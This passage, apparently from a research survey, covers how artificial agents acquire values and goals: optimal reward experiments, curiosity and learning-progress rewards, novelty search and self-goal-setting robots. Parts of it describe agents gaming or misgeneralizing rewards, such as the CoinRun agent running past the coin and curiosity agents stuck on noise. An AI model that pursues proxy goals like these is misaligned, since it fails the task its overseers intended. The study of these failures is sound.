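The best reward also changed how the agents fed. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so agents do better by going back and forth. Agents with the best reward did this, while agents rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box until it closed. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents had lower fitness because they didn't stop to eat.

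### Why a reward only for eating falls short

An agent that gets a reward only for eating can learn to value opening boxes if they contain food. Opening a box predicts a meal, so it acquires value in the way a light did for the rats in the previous section. But each agent has to learn this link for itself, which takes up part of its short life. The learned value would also fade during a long period without food. An inborn reward for opening boxes works from the first step and doesn't fade.

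Singh and colleagues distinguish such rewards from shaping rewards, which engineers add as hints to speed up learning. A standard shaping reward leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged, and its influence disappears as the agent learns. A hint about boxes might therefore have stopped affecting the agent before the food arrived.

Another of their experiments had both food and water in the grid. Fitness increased only while the agent was not hungry. Water contributed nothing directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions the researchers tested, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. A hungry agent did best when thirst lowered its reward by an extra 0.04 per step. With a much larger penalty, agents worked so hard to avoid thirst that they ate too little.

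The most lopsided result came from an agent that had to find worms in a grid of nine squares. Each worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent could see it only from the same square. After the agent ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent planned its movements from what it had learned about the grid, but it assumed that its current observation told it everything it needed to know. It therefore kept predicting food in places where it had found some before.

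The researchers let the reward combine two terms. One paid for eating. The other paid for doing something in a place where the agent had not done it recently, and was equal to $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since it last took that action there. Repeating an action after ten steps was worth 0.9, and repeating it at once was worth nothing. Over lives of 10,000 steps, the average results were:

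| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on not repeating actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the agent usually got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward kept it searching the corridors systematically, although it still predicted the worms just as badly. An agent that could remember which corridors it had already checked would have benefited less from the second term.

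So the best reward depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as on the world. If the agents in the box experiment lived long enough and their surroundings stayed the same, a simple reward for eating would eventually lead them to the best behaviour. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who say that a creature that fully understood how the world works would do best if it wanted as many descendants as possible, but that one with less understanding is better off wanting food and sex.

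Engineers run into the same difficulty when they write rewards by hand. *The Reward Problem* describes an agent for the video game Dota whose designers normally rewarded it using a weighted sum of many signals from the game. When they only rewarded it for winning and penalized it for losing, it learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress levelled off for a while partway through.

Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates extrinsic rewards, such as food, from intrinsic ones, such as play. Both predict reproductive success, but to different degrees. Even sex is only a predictor, though a better one than childhood play.

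### How much this explains about inherited values

The optimal-reward experiments supply much of the evolutionary explanation that Rutkowska found missing for Darwin III. An inborn value can spread if it raises the fitness of creatures that learn from it, even if the value itself doesn't resemble fitness. The theory also suggests that something is a good candidate for an inborn reward if it is useful in nearly every environment but takes too long to learn. Each individual has to learn the things that differ between environments, such as the corner where a box stands.

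This makes some inborn values more plausible than they looked earlier. A value for pushing things seems arbitrary if pushing has no immediate use, but so does a value for opening empty boxes. To defend a value for pushing, a researcher would have to show that infants or robots with that value later do better at something that matters for survival, and that they could not have learned to push when they needed to.

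The experiments also leave open how evolution would find a good reward function. Singh and colleagues did not simulate an evolving population. In the box experiment they tried every reward function on a long list, whereas a real lineage would have to reach a good one through small steps that were each worth keeping. They also let rewards depend only on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, so the search could not have found a reward for visiting a particular room.

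Testing each candidate reward also takes many lifetimes. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues note that earlier results had shown only that helpful rewards exist for agents with limited computing power. They had the agent itself search for a good reward, with the search for good behaviour nested inside that search. The agent revises its reward within its lifetime, but it still judges each revision by an objective that its designer gave it.

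Selection can pass on more than rewards. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) introduces a method in which deep neural networks inherit their starting connections from earlier generations. Learning then changes these connections, and it proceeds faster and differently than it would without the inheritance. Ackley and Littman's earlier agents also inherited a starting action network along with their evaluation network. In principle, a newborn agent could therefore lean towards behaviour that its reward function does not cover. Anyone listing what was built in would need to look beyond the reward function.

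In the box experiment, fitness came only from eating, but the search arrived at a reward for opening boxes as well as for eating. An agent with this reward keeps opening boxes for 10,000 steps without ever finding food, while it is still able to learn, so it would easily pass a test that removed the food. The agent has not acquired a new final value during its life, because its built-in reward already includes opening boxes, but its lineage has. Over generations, a means to food can become something that individuals seek from birth for its own sake. This may be the most convincing way for a new final value to arise from a criterion that doesn't include it.

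Using evolution to explain where built-in values come from avoids the question less in biology than in robotics, because a robot's designers have to choose a fitness function, a choice nobody has to make for animals.

### When the learned aim differs from the reward

Even a well-chosen reward doesn't determine what an agent will learn to seek. The standard demonstration, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the agent got a reward for touching it. When the researchers then put the coin in other places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

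In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had always earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. Cliff and colleagues did essentially the same thing when they varied the size of the arena. In both cases, two different aims produced equally good results under the original conditions, so the researchers added conditions in which only one did.

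In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were more chests than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent collected many more keys than it could use. It was a little like Mill's miser, although this agent had learned to hoard because keys were scarce in training.

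Unlike the value signal in Rohde and Di Paolo's light-seeker, the reward in CoinRun kept the same meaning throughout. The agent would still have earned it by touching the coin.

Later work has tried to predict what agents will prefer from how they were trained. Researchers train an agent to pursue one object, sometimes followed by another, and then put it in an environment with two objects to see which it pursues. If such predictions became reliable, designers could foresee an unintended aim before it caused trouble.

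Other researchers have looked for the aim inside the network. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports on an agent trained in the game Craftax. The investigators used linear probes, which are simple tests of whether particular information can be read from a network's activity. They found no sign that the agent represented its goals in this simple form, and it did not start to pursue other goals when they used the probes' results to alter its activity. Altering its connections worked better. The agent may represent its goals in a more complicated form that the probes missed, but the finding would also fit a network whose aim, like the arena robot's, is spread through its connections and has no separate component.

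Whether agents learn to seek reward itself is also disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* summarises an exchange between two online writers, TurnTrout and gwern. TurnTrout argues that agents learn to do so only under conditions too narrow to apply to more powerful future agents, and gwern replies that a broad range of learning methods produce agents that aim at reward.

The agents in this section suggest that whether an agent aims at reward depends on how it uses that reward. The worm-hunting agent calculates at every step which actions will bring the most reward. If someone changed its reward function, it would change its plans at once, so it is fair to say that it aims at reward. The box-opening agent stores estimates learned from past rewards, and after the same change it would act as before until new experience corrected them. The trained CoinRun agent doesn't use reward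 when it chooses a movement. Reward shaped its connections during training, and these now send it to the end of the level.

### A new goal or a mistake about the old one?

Calling the CoinRun agent's behaviour a mistaken generalisation suggests that it has the right goal but applies it wrongly. That description suits the worm-hunting agent rewarded only for eating. It was looking for worms but wrongly predicted where they would be, and it would have eaten a worm if it had happened to land on one.

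It suits the CoinRun agent less well. If the agent were after the coin and expected it to be at the end, it should have changed course when a coin came into view elsewhere, but it often ran past. Its goal is therefore better described as reaching the end, and running past the coin is a mistake only relative to what the designers intended or the reward the agent missed. A third possibility is that the agent had learned to recognise a coin only in its usual place by the end. Watching the agent run past a coin can't rule this out, and the question is hard to settle because goals are difficult to find inside trained networks.

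If going to the end was the agent's goal, nobody had specified it in the reward function or wanted it. This is enough for the weak form of the question about built-in values, but the strong form requires much more than the experiment shows. The researchers tested the agent after training, when its connections no longer changed, so it kept going to the end for the same trivial reason that a robot arm keeps its behavior once its learning has stopped. In the runs with randomly placed coins, when going to the end no longer reliably brought the reward, the agent learned to go for the coin instead. The goal of reaching the end would therefore probably not have lasted if the agent had gone on learning.

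## Rewarding learning progress or novelty instead of an outcome

Every built-in value described so far has marked some outcome as good, such as the taste of a cube, a meal or a coin. A designer can instead reward changes in what the agent knows, without specifying any behaviour. Psychologists had already proposed something similar for animals, as *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) recounts. Robert White argued that needs such as food, sex and bodily safety cannot explain why animals explore. Daniel Berlyne suggested that the most rewarding situations lie between the familiar and the completely new. Psychologists call such motives intrinsic motivation because they come from the agent's own learning or activity rather than from an outside task.

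This kind of reward might also ease the trade-off between specific and general values, because it can apply to any activity but favours some over others at a given moment.

### Why rewarding surprise goes wrong

The simplest form of artificial curiosity rewards prediction error. The robot predicts what its sensors will register after an action, and the further off the prediction is, the larger the reward. This draws the robot towards things it can't yet predict.

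The method works well if everything in the robot's world is learnable and equally noisy. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that in an ordinary room, the robot might discover that it bounces unpredictably when it runs fast into a wall, and keep doing it. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot cannot measure its own body and the wall precisely enough to predict it.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching a television that shows static, which researchers now call the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) explains that prediction error combines two sources of uncertainty: the agent's own ignorance, which it can reduce by collecting more data, and random noise, which no amount of data will help it predict.

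Rewarding learning progress, the rate at which the agent's errors are falling, avoids the trap. Suppose a robot can press a switch that lights a lamp, bat a hanging ball, or watch a screen full of static. The table gives invented values for its average prediction error on each activity at two points in its life, and shortly before each point.

| Activity | Early: error before, now | Early progress | Later: error before, now | Later progress |
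|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the switch | 0.40, 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0 |
| Batting the ball | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50, 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Watching static | 0.80, 0.80 | 0 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error watches the static at both points, because its error of 0.80 is always the largest. A robot rewarded for progress starts with the switch and later moves on to the ball. By then it has mastered the switch, and the static is unlearnable, so neither earns a reward. Once the error for the ball stops falling too, the robot has no reason to prefer any of the three.

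### Comparing like with like

The robot can't measure progress reliably by simply comparing its latest errors with its earlier ones. If it turned from the static to the lamp, its error would drop from 0.80 to 0.02. It would count this as progress of 0.78, about three times the largest real progress in the table, although it had learned nothing. It would then tend to switch activities just to make its error drop.

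Oudeyer and colleagues therefore wrote a program, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, that compares errors only within the same kind of situation, and the robot has to work out the kinds for itself. It stores each experience as a list of numbers giving its sensor readings, its motor settings and what it sensed next. At first all experiences belong to one region. When a region holds too many, the program splits it in two at some value of one sensor reading or motor setting, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and record of errors.

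The learning progress in region $n$ is

$$L_n(t)=\langle e_n(t-\tau)\rangle-\langle e_n(t)\rangle,\qquad \langle e_n(t)\rangle=\frac{1}{\theta+1}\sum_{i=0}^{\theta}e_n(t-i)$$

Here $e_n$ is the squared prediction error, and $t$ counts only the actions that fell within that region. The angle brackets denote an average over recent errors, so that one lucky guess doesn't count as progress. The researchers typically set $\tau$ to 15 and $\theta$ to 25, so the program compares the average of the last 26 errors with the same average 15 actions earlier.

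The robot samples possible actions, finds the region each would fall into, and picks the one whose region has recently shown the most progress. About a third of the time, it acts at random instead. Without these random actions, it might never find out that an activity it had neglected had become learnable.

The program was first tested on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot could set the speed of each wheel and the pitch of a sound, and had to predict its distance from a toy without being told that pitch mattered more than wheel speed. Sounds in one range of pitches made the toy move randomly, sounds in another made it stop, and sounds in a third made it jump to the robot.

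After about 250 random actions, the program made its first split, by pitch. The robot then concentrated on making the toy jump to it, which is easy to predict because the distance is always close to zero. Later it turned to making the toy stop, where the distance depends on the robot's wheels. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move randomly. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the distance to the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that always acted at random, although random action worked better early on.

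### The Playground Experiment

The better-known test used a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat. One toy was suitable for biting and another for bashing. The dog couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite in the direction it was facing. Five numbers controlled these movements: two for head direction, one for crouch depth, and two for the strength and angle of the bash.

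The dog had three yes-or-no sensors. One detected whether an object was in view, which the researchers made easy by sticking black and white patterns on the toys. Another detected whether something was in its mouth, and the third whether something was swinging in front of it. The dog had to predict what all three sensors would read after each action. It didn't know that biting works only near an object, or that it had to be looking at a toy to detect that bashing it had made it swing. Most random actions had no effect on the mouth and swing sensors.

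In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in most detail, the dog began with random actions and then went through these periods:

1. It only moved its head.
2. It bit in all directions, without favouring the biteable toy.
3. It bashed in all directions.
4. It looked around one of the toys, so that the toy moved in and out of view.
5. It bit the biteable toy, often successfully, and returned to this a little later.
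6. It bashed the other toy, often successfully.

Each run took most of a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand of the dog's actions, trained a model to predict their effects, and ran the curiosity program on the model 200 times. In 34% of the runs, the simulated dog went through a period of just looking and tried both biting and bashing indiscriminately before aiming them at the right toys. It had a period of frequent successful biting in all 200 runs and of frequent successful bashing in 78% of them. Biting usually came before bashing, but in some runs bashing came first.

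The usual order probably depends on how many settings control each action. Looking around has two, biting three and bashing four, so the dog can learn most quickly to predict the effects of looking. The designers' choice of settings therefore had much the same effect as a timetable, though they didn't write one. If they had given bashing one setting and biting six, the dog would presumably have taken up bashing first.

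The robot dog in this experiment had no value for bashing, yet it came to spend long periods bashing a toy. This answers Rutkowska's doubt that a robot could take up slapping without a value for it. However, the dog's designers had supplied the bash as a ready-made movement, along with a sensor that detected its effect, so the dog discovered only where and when the movement worked.

The play mat was also unusually simple. The robot dog waited for the toys to come to rest after every action, so nothing it did affected what it could do next. It considered only the progress it expected from its next action. A child who has to fetch a chair to reach a new toy must get through several dull steps first. Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would need a more elaborate learning method for this.

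### Learning progress with larger networks

Splitting experience on one sensor reading or motor setting at a time suits a robot with three sensors and five motor settings, but is less practical for an agent that sees through a camera. In one of Hou and colleagues' tests, each image had 160 by 120 pixels with three colour values each, or 57,600 numbers.

Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two neural networks instead of regions. One predicts the agent's next observation. The other predicts how large the error would have been before the first network's latest update. The reward is the difference:

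$$r_t = g(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current error, and $g(o_t,a_t)$ is the expected logarithm of the earlier error for the same observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. The second network thus serves the same purpose as the regions, because it compares the current error with the agent's earlier errors in similar circumstances. Static on a screen is as unpredictable after the update as before it, so the average reward for watching it is zero.

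Hou and colleagues compared the method with earlier kinds of artificial curiosity on images of handwritten digits, in a three-dimensional maze and in Atari video games, all with distracting noise. They report that its reward settled faster, that the agent reached more states in the maze, and that it scored higher in the games. In the games the agent also received the game score as a reward, so those results show that learning progress can help with a task somebody has set, but they aren't evidence that the agent formed new goals.

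The researchers also prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero only when the agent has gained no information, and that it is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. The activity with the largest reward may still not be the most informative one.

Other rewards for exploration can fail more obviously. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an imaginary machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then the display goes dead. Play keeps the display active, showing digits that the agent controls and colours that change at random.

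Inspection is more informative than play. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it could imitate the display's output itself, but no finite period of silence can establish that the alarm will never ring. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly maximises a reward for surprising observations will nevertheless choose play. An agent rewarded for influence over what it will observe will also choose play, as will one rewarded for observations it has rarely made, if it has at least 64 steps to collect its reward.

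Each of these agents has learned to do exactly what its reward favours. The example shows that a reward can resemble curiosity and still lead an agent away from knowledge. A reward for learning progress should at least not favour the display, because the agent's predictions of it can't improve. Rewarding the total information the agent gains does better. Viteri and colleagues prove that this reward favours every genuine improvement in exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite, the agent gives each of them some chance of being the real one, and later gains count as much as early ones.

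### Breeding robots for being different

A breeder can leave out the outcome too. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley devised novelty search, which keeps and copies the controllers that behave most differently from earlier ones. It scores a controller $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

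where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th most similar behaviour. Lehman and Stanley's reason for trying this was that a fitness function can penalise the steps that lead to success. An early two-legged robot that swings its legs rhythmically and falls over may score worse than one that simply topples forwards, although swinging its legs is closer to walking.

They tested the idea on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends that came close to the goal. An ordinary fitness function rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, so it favoured those that got stuck in the dead ends. Novelty search described each robot's behaviour by the place where it finished, and rewarded it for finishing somewhere new. Both methods used the same program to breed the robots' neural networks, which started small and could grow. As a control, they also selected robots at random. Each run in the enclosed mazes tested up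 to 250,000 robots.

| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness function | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average to find a solution, while rewarding closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting robots at random.

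The last row shows that novelty search depends on closed walls, which keep it on useful behaviour much as a fitness function is supposed to. Inside closed walls, a robot soon runs out of new places to finish unless it gets better at finding its way. With two walls missing, it can always finish somewhere new by wandering off into empty space.

The method also needs a designer to decide which differences in behaviour count. Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptions of behaviour in the hard maze. Recording a robot's position 200 times along its route, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into only 16 squares made the search about three times slower. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the success rate fell to 11 runs in 40. A robot in a dead end may be as far from the goal as one partway along the correct route. The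 two then have the same description, so the search may not keep the one on the correct route.

Novelty search did better outside mazes too. In 50 runs with a simulated two-legged robot, the best walkers it found covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for a fitness function that rewarded distance. This time the designers described behaviour by the robot's position at each second, because timing matters in walking.

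The maze experiments show that selection can produce a robot that reaches a particular place without rewarding robots for getting closer to it. The search treated that place like any other where no robot had yet finished. However, the designers still built the goal into every robot by giving it a sensor for the goal's direction. The robots themselves did not seek novelty. The archive was outside them, like the scoring program for the bred arm at the start, and they had no access to it.

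### Four motives in the same robot

Merrick's comparison, mentioned earlier for its distinction between values and goals, shows how much the choice of motive matters in a physical robot. Merrick built a crab-like robot from Lego, with one motor for the legs on each side and sensors for tilt and acceleration. It learned under four different value systems, with five half-hour runs for each:

- Novelty was high for unfamiliar sensor readings. It fell with repetition and recovered if a reading stayed away.
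- Interest was highest for readings of moderate novelty.
- Competence rewarded the robot for staying with a situation as long as it was still learning there.
- The control gave random rewards.

All three motives produced more stable behaviour than random rewards, with stability measured as time spent repeating a cycle of movements. With novelty or interest, the robot repeated a cycle for a short time, left it, and came back up to three times. With competence, it repeated each cycle for longer but tended not to return, presumably because there was nothing left to learn. Random rewards mostly taught it to hold one posture, whereas competence and interest mostly produced cycles of two actions, and novelty mostly produced cycles of three. The number of different cycles didn't clearly differ between the motives.

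None of the motives led the crab to walk. It mostly learned to raise and lower its legs. A simpler robot, with a single motor for all its legs, had learned to walk under a variant of the competence reward that also penalised staying still. When Merrick removed the interest reward's penalty for very familiar readings, the robot never left its starting posture, because staying put earned a tiny reward and the expected reward for anything else was zero.

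The robot did as well with novelty as with interest despite sensor noise, although researchers usually expect noise to mislead a novelty-seeker. According to Merrick, random readings rarely recur often enough for the robot to learn an action that produces them. In the noisy-TV problem, by contrast, the agent can find the television in the same place every time. A reward for surprise is therefore most risky when the agent can learn how to keep getting random results.

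### What the designer still supplies

Rewarding learning progress avoids the part of Rutkowska's objection that concerns specific values, because nobody has to give a robot separate values for grasping, pushing and slapping, or explain how evolution produced each one. But the designer still decides what the robot can sense, which movements it can make and, at least in part, which situations count as similar. The robot dog had no microphone among its three sensors, so a squeaking toy would have been no more rewarding than a silent one.

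Learning progress would be less useful without these limits. *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Real World Sensorimotor Skills with Developmental Constraints* (Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan, 2013) gives the example of a one-year-old with a book. The child could learn to throw it into various boxes, tear it, taste it, or predict the order of its pictures, and could then start on every other object in the house. Even if the activities never got harder, there would be more of them than the child could learn in a lifetime.

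Rewarding learning progress is circular because the robot is supposed to use its progress to choose what to explore, but it can measure its progress at something only by exploring it a little first. If there are endlessly many things to try, it needs another way to decide which ones to sample. Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan conclude that curiosity must be combined with built-in movements, suitable ways of describing tasks, a body whose abilities mature gradually, and guidance from other people.

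This is a large concession, but it only partly restores the original objection, because a ready-made bite makes biting easier to discover without marking it as good. Animals' bodies and senses also limit what they can learn, so it would be unreasonable to require a robot to have no such limits. A harder problem is that the designer may have already put much of the interesting behaviour into the list of movements. The robot dog's designer put in quite a lot of it by providing a bite, a bash and a sensor for each.

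### Many new goals, or one fixed goal?

Someone watching the robot dog could say that it wanted to look around, then to bite and finally to bash, while someone who had read its program could say that it only ever wanted to learn. Oudeyer and colleagues' description favours the second view, because they compare learning progress to an animal's food level, as a quantity that the robot tries to keep high.

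Learning is an unusual goal, if it is a goal at all, because no state of the world counts as its end. It therefore lacks the stop rule that Rutkowska saw in value schemes. When the robot succeeds at learning one activity, that activity stops being rewarding and the robot moves on to another. But the value placed on learning stays fixed, whatever the robot learns.

The activities depend completely on the value placed on learning progress. Every run includes the removal test automatically, because biting stops bringing progress as the dog's predictions about it improve, and the dog then moves on. By contrast, Darwin VII's taste for stripes could last as long as striped cubes kept tasting good. A robot driven only by learning progress will abandon anything it fully understands, so this value is an especially poor source of new final values.

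Bashing may not even have become a derived goal. The dog returned to it because experience had linked such actions to progress, but it was not trying to make the toy swing. A bash that missed could improve its predictions as much as one that hit, so its only reason to correct its aim was that varying its aim helped it learn. Oudeyer and colleagues say that their program contains no explicit goals, and they regard the emergence of goals from such a system as one of the most challenging open problems. To pursue the swinging as a goal, the dog would have needed a way to set that result as a target and detect when an action fell short of it.

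## Robots and software agents that form their own goals

To pursue a goal, an agent needs a way to identify the intended result and a way to tell whether its last action produced it. Engineers usually program both by hand. In a typical reaching robot, one routine finds the object in the camera image, another finds the hand, and the controller moves the hand to the object. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) proposed a way for a robot to learn both routines from its rewards alone.

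### Goals as a summary of reward

Rolf and Asada define a goal as a set of world states that an agent, in a particular situation, wants to bring about by its own action. A sunny day can't be a goal, because the agent can't cause one. Maximizing reward can't be a goal either, because the agent would never be finished, and the same applies to the robot dog's learning progress. A goal is a set of states rather than a single state because most details don't matter. For example, the goal of having a hand on a cup can be met at any room temperature.

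They then ask what information could tell an agent which states to treat as goals. A teacher could label them, but then the goals would come from outside. The statistics of the agent's sensor readings show what usually happens, not what is worth having. That leaves reward. Rolf and Asada conclude that goals don't create desires but describe them, as a short summary of what rewarded outcomes have in common. In their notation:

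$$r(c,a) = -\lVert h(c)-f(a)\rVert^2 + e_c(c) + e_a(a)$$

Here $c$ is the context, what the agent senses before it acts, and $a$ is its action. The function $h$ extracts a goal from the context, and $f$ describes the action's effect in the same terms so that the agent can compare them. The closer the effect is to the goal, the higher the reward. The term $e_c$ covers anything good or bad about the situation regardless of the action, and $e_a$ covers anything good or bad about the action regardless of the situation, such as effort.

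Suppose a robot's hand slides along a rail to position $a$, a ball lies at position $c$, and the reward is $-(c-a)^2$. The robot doesn't know this formula and only records positions and rewards, such as a reward of −4 when the ball is at 3 and the hand is at 5. The formula expands to $-c^2+2ca-a^2$. Only the middle term involves both the ball and the hand, so only that term makes the best action depend on where the ball is. Rolf and Asada's method fits the rewards with many such products, takes the part that mixes context (here, the ball's position) and action (the hand's position), and splits it into two factors. The context factor becomes the goal and the action factor becomes the outcome. If there are many mixed terms, the method keeps the few combinations that affect the reward most.

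The split isn't unique, because $2ca$ also equals $2\times(10c)\times(a/10)$. This would make the goal ten times as large and the outcome a tenth as large, and the other two terms would change to keep the total the same. Rolf and Asada choose the split that keeps those two terms as small as possible.

They show that the method can approximate any continuous reward function, but this result is of limited help because it includes rewards that involve no goal. If the reward on the rail were $2ca$, with both positions measured from the left end, the hand would do best to go as far right as it could, wherever the ball was. But $2ca$ equals $-(c-a)^2+c^2+a^2$, so the method would still identify the ball's position as the goal. Describing a reward in terms of a goal therefore doesn't show that the agent has one. The description is a good guide to behaviour only if $e_a$ is too small to change which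 action is best.

### A website and a robot arm

Rolf and Asada first tried the method on a reward that came from outside. In this test, a news website shows one story in a prominent position on its front page and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks on it. They used records of about 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page on one day in October 2011, with 49 stories and 116 yes-or-no facts about each visitor. The method turned the facts about a visitor into a goal, which was roughly a topic of interest, and placed each story among the same topics.

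Choosing stories by general popularity, without any goals, would have brought an estimated 2.06 times as many clicks as choosing at random. Using goals with five dimensions raised this to more than 2.25, and adding more dimensions raised it to slightly above 2.3. An older way of compressing the data needed at least eight dimensions to pass 2.15. The learned goals were therefore a compact summary of the task, though most of the improvement over chance came from popularity. Nobody could check whether the dimensions matched topics, because Yahoo had anonymized the data.

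The second experiment is more relevant to infants and robots because its reward did not specify a task. A simulated arm with three joints moved in front of a camera, which could also see one object. The program calculated how strongly each part of the picture stood out from its surroundings, averaged this over each area about as large as the robot's field of view, and used the highest average as the reward. The hand and the object both stand out, so the most rewarding view has them close together.

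The robot had to work out which parts of its input mattered. It received six numbers: two for the object's position, two for the hand's previous position and two that were random noise. While learning to extract a goal from them, it also practised by choosing joint angles that should bring about the current goal, varying them a little at random, and learning from the outcome. It made a million movements in each of five runs.

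The goals it learned came to closely match the object's position, with an error of about 0.05 on a scale where a constant guess scores 1. Its description of its own actions came to match the position of its hand, with an error of about 0.2. By the end, the hand touched the object every time. It touched nearby objects with its inner part and distant ones with its outer part, since nobody had specified which point on the hand should make contact.

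Darwin III needed a value network built to detect when its hand was near an object. Rolf and Asada's arm learned to reach from a reward whose definition included neither a hand nor an object, which is close to the more general kind of value Rutkowska had called for. The designers still helped a good deal by supplying the positions as ready-made numbers, deciding that goals should have two dimensions, and leaving the scene otherwise empty. If the scene had also contained a brightly patterned lamp, the arm might well have learned to reach for the lamp.

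Rolf and Asada end by asking whether these are the robot's "own" goals. They are in the sense that nobody specified reaching and the robot uses its representation of the object to guide its movements. But Rolf and Asada's theory implies that the goals still depend on the reward. If having the hand near the object stopped making the view more interesting, further learning would change the summary. The arm might keep reaching for a while, because its movements are trained on the goal and not directly on the reward, but only until the goal changed. Reaching is therefore a derived goal, though an unusually clear one, since an experimenter can observe it directly inside the robot.

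### How an autotelic agent sets itself tasks

The arm's goal was always the object's location. An autotelic agent generates and selects the goals it pursues. An imaginary robot that pushes a ball around a table shows how this usually works.

The robot first needs a way to describe outcomes, such as the ball's two coordinates in centimetres. It then picks a target from the possible descriptions, say (40, 25), and tries to get the ball there. The network that controls its arm receives the target along with the sensor readings, so the robot can use the same network for every target. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) write such a controller as $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the robot is pursuing goal $g$.

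Next the robot scores its attempt. If it accepts anything within 3 cm of its goal, (40, 25), it gets a reward of 1 when the ball stops at (38, 25) and 0 when the ball stops outside that range. Baldassarre and colleagues call this a pseudo-reward. Having the ball at (40, 25) is good only because the robot has chosen to put it there. Many agents also learn from their misses. If the ball ends up at (10, 5), the robot can store the movement as a good way of sending a ball there.

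Finally, the agent chooses its next target. A common method is to favour targets where its success rate is rising, because choosing at random would waste many attempts on targets it always hits or can't reach. This applies the idea of learning progress to competence instead of prediction.

Unlike the robot dog, this robot counts a miss as a failure and corrects its aim. The position (40, 25) is a real goal, but it is new only within a fixed goal space. A robot that favours progress will also drop the goal once it can reach the position reliably.

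### Goal spaces made of pictures and words

An agent can also learn the set of possible goals it chooses from. Nair, Pong and colleagues did this in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) with a robot arm that saw its workspace through a camera. The robot first moved at random and collected images. A neural network learned to compress each image into a short list of numbers from which it could roughly rebuild the image. The robot then picked a new list of numbers at random, treated the corresponding image as its goal, and tried to make the camera view match it. Its reward was higher the closer the list for the camera view was to the list for the goal. It learned to reach and to push a puck without being given the coordinates of its hand or the puck.

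The designers no longer had to decide that the puck's position mattered, but they still chose to represent outcomes as pictures and to judge a description by how well the picture could be rebuilt from it. Because the arm takes up many more pixels than the puck, a network trained to rebuild pictures may describe the arm accurately and the puck poorly. The robot's imagined goals also resemble what it has already seen. If its random movements never knocked the puck off the table, it would be unlikely to imagine a table without a puck.

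Language can let agents form goals that differ more from their earlier ones. In 2020 Cédric Colas and colleagues presented the agent IMAGINE in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. The agent acted in a simulated playground with animals, plants, furniture, food and water. A simulated partner described in short sentences what the agent had just done, such as grasping a plant of a certain colour or making an animal grow. The agent used these sentences as goals and learned from them to judge whether a sentence was true of what it saw.

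IMAGINE also made up new sentences. When two sentences differed by a single word, it treated the two words as interchangeable and swapped them in other sentences. After hearing about growing animals and grasping plants, it could therefore set itself the goal of growing a plant, although its partner had never described a plant growing. In the playground, animals grew with food or water, but plants grew only with water. An agent that generalised directly from animals would bring plants food about as often as water. IMAGINE could recognise growth, so it could find out that only water worked by practising the imagined goal. Agents that imagined goals explored more and did better on unfamiliar instructions than agents that used only sentences they had heard. They also imagined some impossible goals, such as making furniture grow.

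As with the ball on the table, these were new goals within a fixed goal space. The space contained many more goals than the agent had heard described, but its vocabulary came from the partner. IMAGINE could not have set itself the goal of hiding something if its partner had never described hiding.

### Goals proposed by language models

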